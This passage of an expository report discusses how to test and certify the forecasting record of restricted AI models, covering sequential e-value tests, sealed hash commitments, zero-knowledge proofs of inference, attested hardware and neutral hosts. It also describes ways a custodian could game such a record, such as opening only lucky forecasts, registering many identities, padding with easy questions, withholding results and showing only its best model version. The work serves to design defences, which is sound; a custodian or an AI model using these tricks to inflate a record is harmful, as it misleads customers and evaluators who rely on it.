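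An e-value avoids the problem, and for a single probability level it is easy to build by hand. Suppose the model always says 90% and the tester suspects 80%. The tester starts with 1 and multiplies after each result by the probability that 80% gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that 90% gave to it:

- If the event happens, multiply by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89.
- If it does not, multiply by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

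After 70 forecasts with 56 hits and 14 misses, the product is about 22. The tester rejects the model as soon as the product reaches 20.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the model at the model's own odds. If 90% is right, each bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. The gambler then cannot raise the average above 1 by choosing when to stop. So if the model is right, the product, like the likelihood ratio against a benchmark, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) state the general rule, Ville's inequality, in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*.

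If the true rate is 80%, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of 0.8 × ln 0.89 + 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.044, per forecast. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the alarm comes after roughly 70 forecasts on average, though some runs take much longer. Tests that can be stopped at any time usually have less power than fixed ones. Here, the product reaches 20 by the 86th forecast about 70% of the time, while the fixed test has an 80% chance of catching the same error with 86 forecasts and also checks for underconfidence.

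This e-value detects only errors close to the one the tester assumed. Six hits are enough to cancel one miss, so if the true rate is 87%, the product tends to shrink even though the model is overconfident. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) instead estimate the error from earlier results before each new bet. The bets stay fair because the estimate never uses the outcome being bet on.

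A long run of good forecasts can also delay the alarm if the model later gets worse. After 100 forecasts at a true rate of 90%, the product will typically have fallen to about 0.03. If the true rate then dropped to 80%, the tester would need about 80 more forecasts just to bring the product back to 1. To prevent this, the tester can divide the starting stake into parts and use each part to start a new series of bets on a date fixed in advance.

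Continuous testing can also show when a model went wrong. A full-period test may not detect the errors if forecasts are too low for a year and then too high for a year. Grob and colleagues tested inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and found that calibration failures clustered in particular periods. One family of models was badly overconfident in the United States during the financial crisis and in the euro area during the inflation surge after the pandemic.

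Henzi and Ziegel's own e-values compare a model with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark gives an event a 60% chance and the model gives it 80%. The model has the better expected Brier score only if the true probability is above the midpoint, 70%, so the tester bets against 70%. A tester who expects the model to be right multiplies the product of e-values by 0.8/0.7 if the event happens and by 0.2/0.3 if it doesn't. If the model is right and every question has these same two forecasts, the product reaches 20 after roughly 120 questions.

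This procedure tests the claim that the benchmark is at least as good as the model on every question. Rejecting that claim shows only that the model is better on some questions. In Henzi and Ziegel's study of rain forecasts at Brussels airport, two methods differed by just 0.001 in average Brier score. A standard test of the average difference was inconclusive, but the e-value passed 100. A registry that uses such e-values should therefore also publish the model's average lead over the benchmark.

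### When waiting times overlap

The betting argument, like the guarantee for Dawid and Vovk's test, requires each forecast to be made after the previous result is known. But scientific forecasts often overlap. For example, a custodian might register one in January that settles in July and another in February that settles in August.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a custodian registers ten forecasts of 90% on the same day, and all ten events depend on one batch of reagent. There is a 90% chance that the batch is good and all ten events happen, and a 10% chance that it is bad and none does. So 90% is the right probability for each event. But if the batch is bad, the tester doubles the product ten times, to 1,024. A sound model therefore has a 10% chance of triggering the alarm, when that chance should be at most 5%. This happens because the tester keeps betting at the original odds even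 after the first failure shows that the other nine will follow.

Arnold and colleagues fix the product by splitting the forecasts into streams. If a custodian registers one forecast a month and each takes six months to settle, the January and July forecasts go into one stream, the February and August forecasts into another, and so on. Within each stream, each forecast is registered after the previous one has settled. The tester multiplies within each stream and then averages the six products. This average is a valid e-value on a date fixed in advance.

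Checking it continuously needs more care, because someone who watches all six streams has information that no single stream contains. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show the problem with a test for patterns in a random series of zeros and ones. The test is valid for someone who sees only certain summaries of the data. But when they stopped it at the first run of five zeros in the raw data, its supposed e-value averaged 1.39, while a valid one would average at most 1.

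There are several ways to restore the guarantee:

- Arnold and colleagues take the highest value that each stream has reached, average these, and divide by e × ln h, where h is the number of streams and e is about 2.718. With six streams, the average has to reach 97 instead of 20.
- Henzi and Ziegel reject only if the average would stay above 20 even if every pending result went in the model's favour. Each stream has at most one pending forecast, so in the test of 90% against 80% the threshold rises only to 20/0.89, or 22.5.
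- Choe and Ramdas shrink each stream's evidence before averaging, at a cost that grows with the logarithm of the evidence.

Henzi and Ziegel's rule requires the fewest settled predictions in this example, but it can become very strict. If the tester suspected that events the model gives a 90% chance actually happen 99% of the time, a single miss would multiply a stream's value by 0.1, and the threshold would rise to 200.

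Splitting the forecasts into streams also slows the test. With one forecast a month and a six-month wait, each stream gets only two results a year. A stream typically needs about 70 forecasts to reach the alarm threshold of 20 on its own, which would take 35 years. The fixed test needs 86 forecasts, which would take a little over seven years, although it would also have to allow for any correlation between forecasts.

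Independent questions avoid most of this. If 86 unrelated laboratories each supply one question, the tester can multiply all the results together, even if the custodian registered every forecast on the same day. The order still matters, because failed experiments may finish sooner than successful ones. If 10 of 100 forecasts at 90% fail, as expected from a calibrated model, and those failures arrive first, the product reaches 1,024 before the first success. The registry can prevent this by fixing the counting order when it registers the forecasts.

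## How to prove when a forecast was made and which model made it

These tests all assume that the restricted model produced each forecast before the outcome was known. Outsiders need evidence that the forecast existed by a certain date, that the named model produced it, and that nobody who could influence it already knew the outcome. Cryptography can easily prove the date, and it can now link a forecast to a model, even for some very large models. It cannot prove that the people who could influence the forecast didn't know the outcome.

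### Sealing a forecast

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. To seal its forecast for variant 17, the custodian takes three steps:

1. It joins the exact question, the probability (80.00%) and a long random number, the secret, into one text.
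2. It hashes the text and publishes the result.
3. After the heat test, it publishes the text, so that anyone can hash it again and compare the two results.

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, say that a commitment must be binding, so that the custodian cannot substitute a different forecast later, and hiding, so that nobody can read it early. The hash makes it binding. The hash should also cover the question, because otherwise the custodian could later claim that the 80% belonged to some other experiment.

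The secret prevents the laboratory from working out the forecast from its hash. A probability stated to a hundredth of a percent has only 10,001 possible values, from 0.00% to 100.00%. If the hash didn't include a secret, the laboratory could hash the question with each value in less than a second and see which result matched. A 32-byte secret has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. The custodian also needs a new secret for each forecast, because opening a forecast reveals its secret, and anyone could then guess other forecasts that used the same one.

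Foresight Arena, the contest on Polymarket questions, uses this procedure in rounds of about seven questions. An agent writes each forecast as a whole number from 0 to 10,000, hashes the list with the round's number and a 32-byte secret, and submits the hash before a deadline. It then reveals the forecasts and the secret, and a program on the Polygon blockchain checks them against the hash. When the questions settle, the program reads the outcomes from the same service Polymarket uses and calculates the scores.

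Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's hash formula does not include the agent's name. Unless the program rejects duplicates, a rival could submit a copy of another agent's hash, wait for that agent to open it, and then open the copy with the same numbers. A registry can prevent this by putting the forecaster's name in the sealed text.

### Who vouches for the date

If the registry operator is the only one dating the hashes, it could backdate one as a favour to the custodian. A blockchain makes this much harder because many computers hold copies of the record and anyone can check the order of the entries. A simpler option is a timestamp authority, which signs the hash together with the date and never sees the forecast.

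PRML, a small open-source project seeking funding on Manifund, uses timestamps of this kind to show that AI developers chose the pass mark for a test before running it. It can also record the hash in a public log. Its developer says that a PRML receipt does not prove the result correct, and that the main technical gap is linking the commitment to the later run.

Foresight Arena also doesn't prove which model made a forecast. Each record belongs to whoever holds a particular signing key, and the holder could switch models between rounds or type in the numbers by hand without invalidating the hashes or dates.

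### Publishing a hash of the model

The custodian can publish a hash of the model's weights before the first forecast. The hash commits the custodian to one file without revealing its contents. An inspector with access to the weights could later confirm that the file had not changed and run the same questions through the model. But a custodian could hash one model and take the forecasts from another, and nobody without access would notice.

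Even an inspector who reruns the model may not get exactly the same answer. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, and its rounding can vary with the software and with how the machine groups requests (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). If this changes one word, it affects every word after it, so an honest rerun might give 75% instead of 80%. The method in *TOPLOC* still requires the inspector to have the weights, but it tolerates small rounding differences because it compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. In the paper's tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

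### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here, the statement is that the model behind a published commitment produced a given answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights.

Until recently, this was impractical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per answer for zkLLM, a 2024 system for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much more capable system, FlashProve, on 2 November, and Solberg's Sable followed the same month.

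| System | Largest model reported | Proving time | Longest text | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | about 15 minutes per answer | – | yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 1,024 tokens | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | no |

(A token is a word or part of a word. The times for FlashProve and Sable are for a single graphics processor.)

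Proofs still take far longer to produce than answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per processor at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the same text. That is a serious obstacle for a busy chatbot, but a registry may have only a few hundred forecasts to prove and can do so over the months before the outcomes are known. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so 200 such proofs would cost about $13.

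Length is a bigger problem, because a model that reasons before it answers can easily use several thousand tokens, and FlashProve's limit of 1,024 includes the question. Sable allows more, but it does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model entirely, so Sable currently suits open models. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable reported a limit of 16,000 tokens for its zero-knowledge system.

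FlashProve and Sable also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. This version does not always give the same answer as the original. Solberg found that, on a standard text collection, Sable's most likely next token matched the original model's 86% of the time. A proved record therefore describes the whole-number version, and customers can rely on the record only if the custodian gives them that version too.

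By default, FlashProve proves a single token, the model's most likely continuation of a given text. If the text contains a question and some reasoning, and the next token is "80", the proof shows that the model would output 80 after that text. It does not show that the model generated the reasoning, which a staff member could have written to lead to 80. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

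The prompt also needs checking, because a custodian could add "our chemists expect 80%" to hidden instructions and then truthfully prove that the model answered 80%. The registry can prevent this by requiring the question setter's exact prompt, with nothing added. If the model searches the literature, the search results are also part of its input, and Song notes that a proof of the model's calculations does not show that this outside material is true.

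Methods that need less computation check only a random sample of the calculations. Anchuri and colleagues' method takes milliseconds but reveals some of the model's internal values. Song's FlashProve-Next works with the ordinary floating-point model and hides its weights. But Song designed it to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The forecast may be one token out of several hundred, so a change from 20% to 80% could easily go undetected. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output.

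### Attested hardware

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which program they are running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with this key, and outsiders check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. If the program includes the model and also signs each forecast, outsiders can detect from the signatures whether a custodian has switched models or edited a forecast.

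Hardware attestation avoids the computation that a mathematical proof requires and works with the ordinary version of the model. But as Song observes, it requires trusting the chip maker's keys and internal software, as well as the chip's resistance to attackers who measure power use or timing. A custodian that owns the machines can open them and has plenty of time to try such attacks. Attestation is therefore good evidence against carelessness or casual cheating, but weaker evidence against cheating by a determined custodian.

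### Giving the model to a neutral host

Earthquake scientists solved much of this problem without advanced cryptography. In 2001, a working group called RELM (Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models) began planning a contest between models. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes the first round. Each team used only data from before 2006 to state how many earthquakes it expected in California from 2006 to 2011, by place, time and magnitude. The effort grew into CSEP (the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability), which runs testing centres around the world.

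The centres accept either a finished forecast or the software that makes it. For a test in Italy that began on 1 August 2009, modellers submitted eighteen five-year forecasts to the centre at ETH Zurich. They could submit finished forecasts because the numbers would stay the same for all five years. Other models revise their forecasts after every earthquake, so the modellers submit their code, and the centre installs it and runs it on its own data. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) tested only the fixed forecasts against past earthquakes, because a fair test of the others would have required their software at the centre.

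Once a centre has the code, it can also run a test after the events. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) calls this delayed prospective testing, in which the model makes its forecasts without access to any data about those events. A program frozen in January can make a fair forecast in December about an earthquake in June. If no centre holds the code, readers have to trust the modellers. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), the researchers fixed their code before downloading the earthquake data for the final test. Most of those earthquakes had already happened, and knowing about them could have influenced the design, even if the researchers had never looked at the data.

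A neutral host for a restricted model would work in much the same way. It would receive the model's weights and settings, publish a hash of them, and disconnect the machine from the internet. It would then enter each question exactly as its author wrote it and date the answer. This would prevent the model's owner from switching models, adding a hint or changing the forecast afterwards.

Unlike an earthquake model, a gated predictor may be harmful, and every extra copy of its weights is another that could be stolen. The host could instead run a locked machine on the custodian's premises, but would then have to guard against tampering by the custodian's staff. A disconnected model also can't search for new papers, so the host would need to supply a fixed copy of the literature. Still, a host is probably the most practical choice today for a model that reasons at length, because it has no 1,024-token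 limit and can test the version that customers use.

### Showing that nobody knew the outcome

Nobody can know next year's earthquakes, so a dated forecast of them needs no further proof that the forecaster didn't know the outcome. But somebody always learns a laboratory result before it reaches the registry. The custodian's staff may hear it from a collaborator, or a customer may paste unpublished data into the model while asking for help. Organisers mostly have to rely on people to declare such knowledge, as the Prediction Tournament does.

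A few leaked results can be enough to pass. Suppose the registry requires a likelihood ratio of 20 against a benchmark that assigns 50% to every outcome. The custodian gives 90% to the correct outcome on six questions whose results it has seen, and copies the benchmark on the rest. Its ratio is (0.9/0.5)⁶, or about 34, and six correct forecasts at 90% would not look suspicious.

A custodian that runs the experiments itself can cheat even more easily. It could test variant 17 in secret, register a matching forecast, and then report the test as if it had taken place afterwards. Having an independent laboratory run the experiments, and preferably design the variants too, guards against this. If the laboratory sends the sequence on Monday and requires a sealed forecast by Tuesday, the custodian has no time to make and test the enzyme. Someone at the laboratory could still pass on an early result.

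Unrecorded edits are a milder problem and may be well meant. An experienced chemist at the custodian might think the model's forecast of 80% is too high and register 60% instead. If the chemist is usually right, the record improves, but it then measures the model and the chemist together, and customers get only the model.

| What the custodian might do | Sealed and dated hash | Proof that the model gave the answer | Neutral host |
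|---|---|---|---|
| Write the forecast after the announced result | detects it | detects it only with a date | prevents it |
| Use a different model | no | detects it | prevents it |
| Change the number before sealing it | no | detects it if the proof covers the number | prevents it |
| Put a hint in the prompt | no | only if the registry fixes the prompt | prevents it if the setter writes the prompt |
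| Learn the result before fixing the model | no | no | no |

The methods work best together. If the custodian commits to the model before the experiment starts, the question setter writes the whole prompt, and a proof shows that this model gave the registered answer, then the result cannot have influenced the forecast, even if the custodian's staff learn it early. But if the custodian had secretly run the experiment before committing to the model, it could have trained the model on the result, and every proof would still be valid. Cryptography cannot detect an unrecorded experiment or a phone call about its result, so the only real protection is to use an independent laboratory and new questions.

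### When an update starts a new record

A record applies to one version of a model, and a version includes more than the weights. FlashProve-Next's commitment also covers the number format, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word. A forecasting registry should add the search tools and any correction the custodian applies to the output, such as converting every 80% to 60%. If any of these changes, the probabilities may change, so the custodian should start a new record and leave the old one public.

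Combining forecasts from two versions of a model can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose the old version gave 150 events a 90% chance and 135 of them happened, exactly as forecast. The new version gave 50 events a 90% chance, and only 40 happened. For the two versions combined, 175 of 200 events happened, and Dawid and Vovk's z is −1.2, which could easily be luck. For the new version alone, z is −2.4, which is evidence against its calibration. Customers are using the new version, so they need the second figure.

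Two kinds of change don't require a new record. The first leaves every answer the same, such as a move to faster machines. The registry can check this by running the old and new set-ups on a fixed list of old questions, which is easiest with whole-number arithmetic because the outputs should match exactly. The second follows a rule that the custodian fixed in advance. An earthquake model that updates itself after each tremor keeps its record because the test covers the whole procedure, including the updates. A restricted model that reads new papers each week could likewise keep its record, as long as nobody adjusts the procedure by hand.

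A new model version cannot build a track record quickly by answering old questions, because its training data may include the results. It can, however, answer the same new questions as the old version. When the two versions give similar probabilities, luck affects their scores in nearly the same way, so the difference between the scores is less noisy than either score alone.

Frequent updates still leave each version with a short record. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-Rosalind every few months in 2026, but a registry that settles one forecast a month would need years to test each version. A custodian could keep a frozen version in the registry after it stops selling that version, or a host could run the version on later questions. Either would produce a longer record, but of a model that most customers had stopped using.

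## How a custodian can shape the record and what prevents it

A custodian can mislead people even if all its forecasts are dated and genuine, because it may control which forecasts they see, which version of the model made them, which questions the model answered and which results arrive. Simple rules prevent most of this if the registry adopts them before the first forecast. Forecasts too dangerous to publish are the exception, because outsiders have to trust somebody who has seen them.

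### Opening only the lucky forecasts

A custodian could seal contradictory forecasts and open only the one that turns out right. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists of answers. If the custodian seals every list, with each answer at 0% or 100%, one list will be perfect. The custodian can then open that list, which has a Brier score of 0, and keep the other 1,023 closed.

Two rules keep the custodian from choosing which forecasts to reveal. The registry accepts only one forecast per question from each version of the model, and it gives a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, to any forecast that the custodian fails to open by the deadline. The custodian then gains nothing by keeping a forecast closed. Under the log score, the penalty can be the score for the most extreme wrong forecast allowed, which is 6.9 if the registry sets a probability floor of 0.1%. The custodian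 could instead give the secrets needed to open the forecasts to a neutral body, which opens them all on the due date, but someone at that body could then read them early.

The rules that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe for Foresight Arena only partly support their claim that nobody can falsify or selectively report an agent's record. Nobody can alter a forecast once an agent has opened it, but they describe no penalty for an agent that seals its forecasts and never opens them. The deadline for opening forecasts falls before the program reads the outcomes, so agents will often have to decide whether to open them without knowing the results. Market prices keep moving before the deadline, though, and an agent whose forecasts already look bad could leave them unopened. A careful reader could still find the unopened hash on the blockchain, but the published rules don't count it against the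 agent's average.

A bigger gap is that one person can register many identities, since any Ethereum address can register and creating one is free. The service that submits forecasts for agents allows each agent one commitment and one opening per round, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe as protection against fake identities. But the limit applies per address, so one person can still enter a round many times. A round has about seven questions. If there are seven and all are yes-or-no, someone with 128 addresses could submit every possible combination of answers, and one address would get them all right.

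Nobody could cover every list over 50 rounds, but picking the best of a few addresses afterwards still helps. For example, an owner could have 20 addresses that copy market prices near 50% and shift each price five points up or down at random. If the market is right, each address's expected Brier score is 0.0025 worse than the market's. Over 350 questions, luck typically moves each address's average by about 0.0027, so the best of the 20 would beat the market by about 0.0025 on average. The owner can then show a buyer that address without mentioning the other 19.

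A registry for gated predictors can close this gap more easily than an open contest can, because it deals with few organisations and knows who they are. It can require each custodian to register under its legal name and declare any entries by subsidiaries or partners, then list all the entries on one page.

### Testing many versions and showing the best

Choosing the best of several entries also exaggerates how good a real model is. If 20 versions are equally good and their scores are independent, the best one will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. (The standard error is the typical effect of luck on an average score.) For example, suppose each version has a separate set of 200 variants, gives each variant an 80% chance, and is perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier score is 0.16, with a standard error of 0.017. The best of the 20 will score about 0.13, but customers should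 expect 0.16.

The advantage is smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, because much of the luck in their scores is shared. It is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their scores. With a correlation of 0.8, the best-scoring version looks only about 0.8 standard errors better than it is.

AI companies have had this advantage on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies to their prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data from about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions privately without having to publish all the scores. In early 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The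 paper found none from academic laboratories.

They also tested how much luck alone could matter by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck could easily explain the gap, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

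How much a company gains from testing dozens of versions is less clear. The paper's simulations are inconsistent, showing a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. Several of the researchers also disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and has its own models on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because it needs no assumptions about anyone's motives.

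Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time per company. A forecast registry should likewise keep every version's record public, including versions that the custodian never sells.

A custodian may still use private tests to pick its best version, as long as the public record starts afterwards with new questions. The luck that helped that version in the private tests does not carry over to the new questions. The bias arises only when the custodian uses the same outcomes both to select the version and to calculate its published score.

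The registry can also make its test stricter when a custodian enters many versions at once. Requiring a likelihood ratio of 20 limits each version's chance of passing by luck to 5%, but with 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one passes by luck could be as high as 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The registry can limit this overall chance to 5% by averaging the ratios of all 20 versions and requiring the average to reach 20. This works even when the versions' results are related. If the other 19 ratios are close to zero, the best version needs a ratio of about 400.

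Frequent testing also helps developers learn what scores well on a particular test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A custodian could similarly train its model on a question setter's old questions. Bringing in new setters from time to time would limit the benefit.

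### Filling the record with easy questions

A custodian that chooses its own questions can hide a model's poor forecasts by adding easy questions. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to each of 100 difficult events, and only 75 happen. Its calibration error is 0.0225 and its Brier score is 0.21, which is worse than the 0.19 it would get by always forecasting 75%. The custodian then adds 900 questions with nearly certain answers, such as whether a variant will keep any activity. The model gives each a 99% chance, and 99% of them happen. Over all 1,000 questions, its calibration error falls to about 0.002 and its Brier score to 0.03, although its forecasts on the difficult questions have not improved.

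Comparing the model with a benchmark forecaster reveals padding, because the benchmark also assigns 99% on the easy questions, leaving the model with no lead there, and the model still trails on the rest. The custodian could still give its model a lead by choosing questions that are easy for the model and hard for the benchmark, such as questions about the custodian's own enzymes, for which it has years of unpublished measurements. That lead would be real, but customers could not expect the same on their own enzymes.

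The best remedy is to take the choice of experiments away from the custodian. Several laboratories could each give the registry operator a full list of the experiments they plan for the next quarter. The operator would publish a hash of the combined list, then use public random numbers, such as national lottery results, to draw 200 experiments from it. The setter would turn these into questions under a fixed convention, which also prevents the paired-question trick. In Foresight Arena, the organisers' program chooses markets by trading volume and public interest, so agents cannot pick easy ones. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that choosing different markets would change the rankings.

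The custodian must also answer every question it receives, or it could decline the ones that are difficult for its model. If it has a good reason to decline, the registry can enter the benchmark's forecast in the model's place, so that the question doesn't change the model's lead over the benchmark. The registry should publish the number of declined questions, because a model that answers only half the questions is much less useful to a customer.

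### Leaving bad results unsettled

A custodian can make its model's scores look better by delaying unfavorable results. Suppose a model gives each of 100 variants an 80% chance of passing a heat test, but only 60 pass. The custodian, which runs the tests itself, reports the 60 passes and 15 of the failures, and lists the other 25 tests as still in progress. Of the 75 variants with reported results, 60 passed, or 80%, so the overconfident model looks perfectly calibrated.

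Setting a deadline helps, but the registry has to decide how to score a missing result. If a missing result counts as a failure, the custodian could skip testing the variants that its model gave a 10% chance of success, and most of those forecasts would look right. If a missing result voids the question, the custodian could void the questions its model got wrong by withholding the results. Either rule is safe only if the custodian has no control over the laboratory.

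A registry can publish the full range of possible pass rates instead of choosing how to count missing results. In this example, if all 25 missing variants had failed, the pass rate would be 60%, and if all had passed, it would be 85%. That range includes the model's prediction of 80%, but it is too wide for the prediction to count as a success. With only three results missing, the range would be three points wide.

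Foresight Arena leaves unresolved markets out of its scores. This is fairly harmless there because an agent normally cannot delay a market's result.

### Why registration alone does not stop selection

Decades of registration in medicine show that people can register a study and still hide the result. The best evidence comes from *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008). American drug companies must register every trial they plan to use in an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stating in advance how they will collect and analyse the data. They must later report the results by those methods and hand over the raw data. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

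| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by about a third. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the authors highlighted a favourable result other than the main outcome they had registered. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

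The FDA had the complete record because it received both the plans and the results, but few doctors saw it. For eight of the drugs, the researchers had to get paper copies from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

Stronger rules seem to have helped. Leading medical journals began requiring public registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to register trials publicly and report their results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Articles accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 others (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The exaggeration of the average benefit also halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The researchers caution that other pressures, such as lawsuits and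 bad publicity, may explain part of the improvement. Enforcement was also weak, and more than $5 billion in potential fines went uncollected.

Registered studies of prediction models, which are closer to a forecast registry's subject, often have no published results. *Planned but ever published?* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) examined 928 records on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Each described a plan to develop or test a model that predicts a patient's diagnosis or the course of a disease. It found published results for 137. Allowing for how recently some studies had started, it estimated that 3% had published results within two years, 12% within five and just over a quarter within ten.

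About a third of the studies were still recruiting patients, and others may have run out of money or data, so these figures don't show that researchers hid bad models. But a reader cannot tell an abandoned study from a disappointing one, and researchers don't have to explain why they haven't published. In a forecast registry, the laboratory should therefore send its results directly to the operator, who adds every score to the public record on a fixed date without waiting for the custodian to publish anything.

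### When the model chooses the experiments

Selection can also happen without any intent to deceive. The laboratory with twenty enzyme variants used the model sensibly when it made only the ten rated at 80%, but it never tested the other ten forecasts. If a laboratory always works this way, its record contains only high probabilities and can't show how often the model wrongly dismisses a good variant.

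Testing only the variants a model rates highly can hide a large error. Suppose a model gives 100 of 1,000 variants an 80% chance of passing and the other 900 a 5% chance. The laboratory tests only the first 100, and 80 pass, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But 180 of the other 900, or 20%, would also have passed. The record doesn't show that the model gave a 5% chance to more than two thirds of the good variants.

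The remedy is to test all the favourites and a random tenth of the rest, then count each result from the random tenth ten times. In this example, the laboratory tests 90 of the 900 variants and can expect 18 to pass, when the forecasts of 5% implied between four and five. That is already strong evidence of a fault. The Brier score for the whole set then works out as follows:

- The 100 favourites have an average score of 0.16, which adds up to 16.
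- The 90 others have an average score of 0.1825. Their total is 16.4, and counting each ten times makes it 164.
- The sum is about 180. Divided by 1,000 variants, it gives a Brier score of 0.18.

This matches the score the laboratory would expect from testing all 1,000. The scores match because each variant outside the favourites has a one-in-ten chance of selection and counts ten times if selected, so on average it counts once. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Without the weights, the 190 tested variants would give a score of 0.17, because the favourites would make up more than half of the sample instead of a tenth.

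The weights also make the estimate of the average score noisier. These 190 results have an effective sample size of about 110, and the standard error is about 0.034, three times what it would be if the laboratory tested everything. A laboratory that can run more tests could sample a fifth of the rest and count each result five times.

The registry operator should make the random draw after the custodian has sealed its forecasts. If the laboratory's chemists chose the tenth, they would probably pick the variants that looked most promising, and too many would pass. Similarly, if the chemists test only half of the favourites rated at 80% and choose the ones they like best, 90% might pass even though the model's 80% was right for the whole group. The operator can prevent this with a random draw too.

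Some experiments, such as making a virus that the model predicts is unlikely to spread, are too dangerous to run just to check a forecast. The operator should remove these experiments before the draw and publish how many it removed. The record then won't measure the model's accuracy on them.

### Forecasts that are too hazardous to open

Publishing a forecast may be dangerous even when the experiment is safe. A list of the changes that a model predicts would help a virus escape the immune system would be useful to an attacker. The model's custodian therefore has a good reason to withhold some forecasts, but outsiders cannot tell whether a withheld forecast is hazardous or merely embarrassing.

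The custodian should have to label a forecast as hazardous when sealing it, so that it cannot wait for the outcome and then apply the label only to forecasts that failed. It could still apply the label to questions on which it expects the model to do badly, so the registry also needs written criteria for what counts as hazardous.

Readers can work out how much the missing forecasts could matter. Suppose the custodian opens 900 of 1,000 forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.15. These scores add up to 135. Each of the 100 closed forecasts has a score between 0 and 1, so the total for all 1,000 lies between 135 and 235, and the true average lies between 0.135 and 0.235. In general, if a share m of the forecasts is missing and the rest average s, the true average lies between

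(1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m.

If the benchmark's average over all 1,000 questions is 0.20, this record does not prove that the model is better. If the average on the opened forecasts stayed the same, the model would be certain to beat the benchmark only if the custodian withheld at most 58 of the 1,000. Withholding can have a larger effect on the log score, where the 100 closed forecasts could add up to 0.69 to the average even with a floor of 0.1% on forecast probabilities.

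These limits allow for the extreme case in which the model was completely certain and wrong 100 times, which is very unlikely for a model that does well elsewhere. The custodian could narrow the range by proving, without opening the forecasts, that they all lie between 10% and 90%. Each closed forecast would then score between 0.01 and 0.81, and the true average would be between 0.136 and 0.216, which still includes the benchmark's 0.20.

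### Scoring by cleared reviewers

To get an actual score for the closed forecasts, someone outside the custodian has to see them. The registry could appoint a small panel of reviewers with security clearance, or whatever vetting the custodian requires of its own customers. They would work in five steps:

1. The custodian opens the hazardous forecasts to the reviewers only. They check each one against its public commitment, and check that none is missing.
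2. They compare each forecast with the written criteria. If one is not hazardous, the custodian has to publish it.
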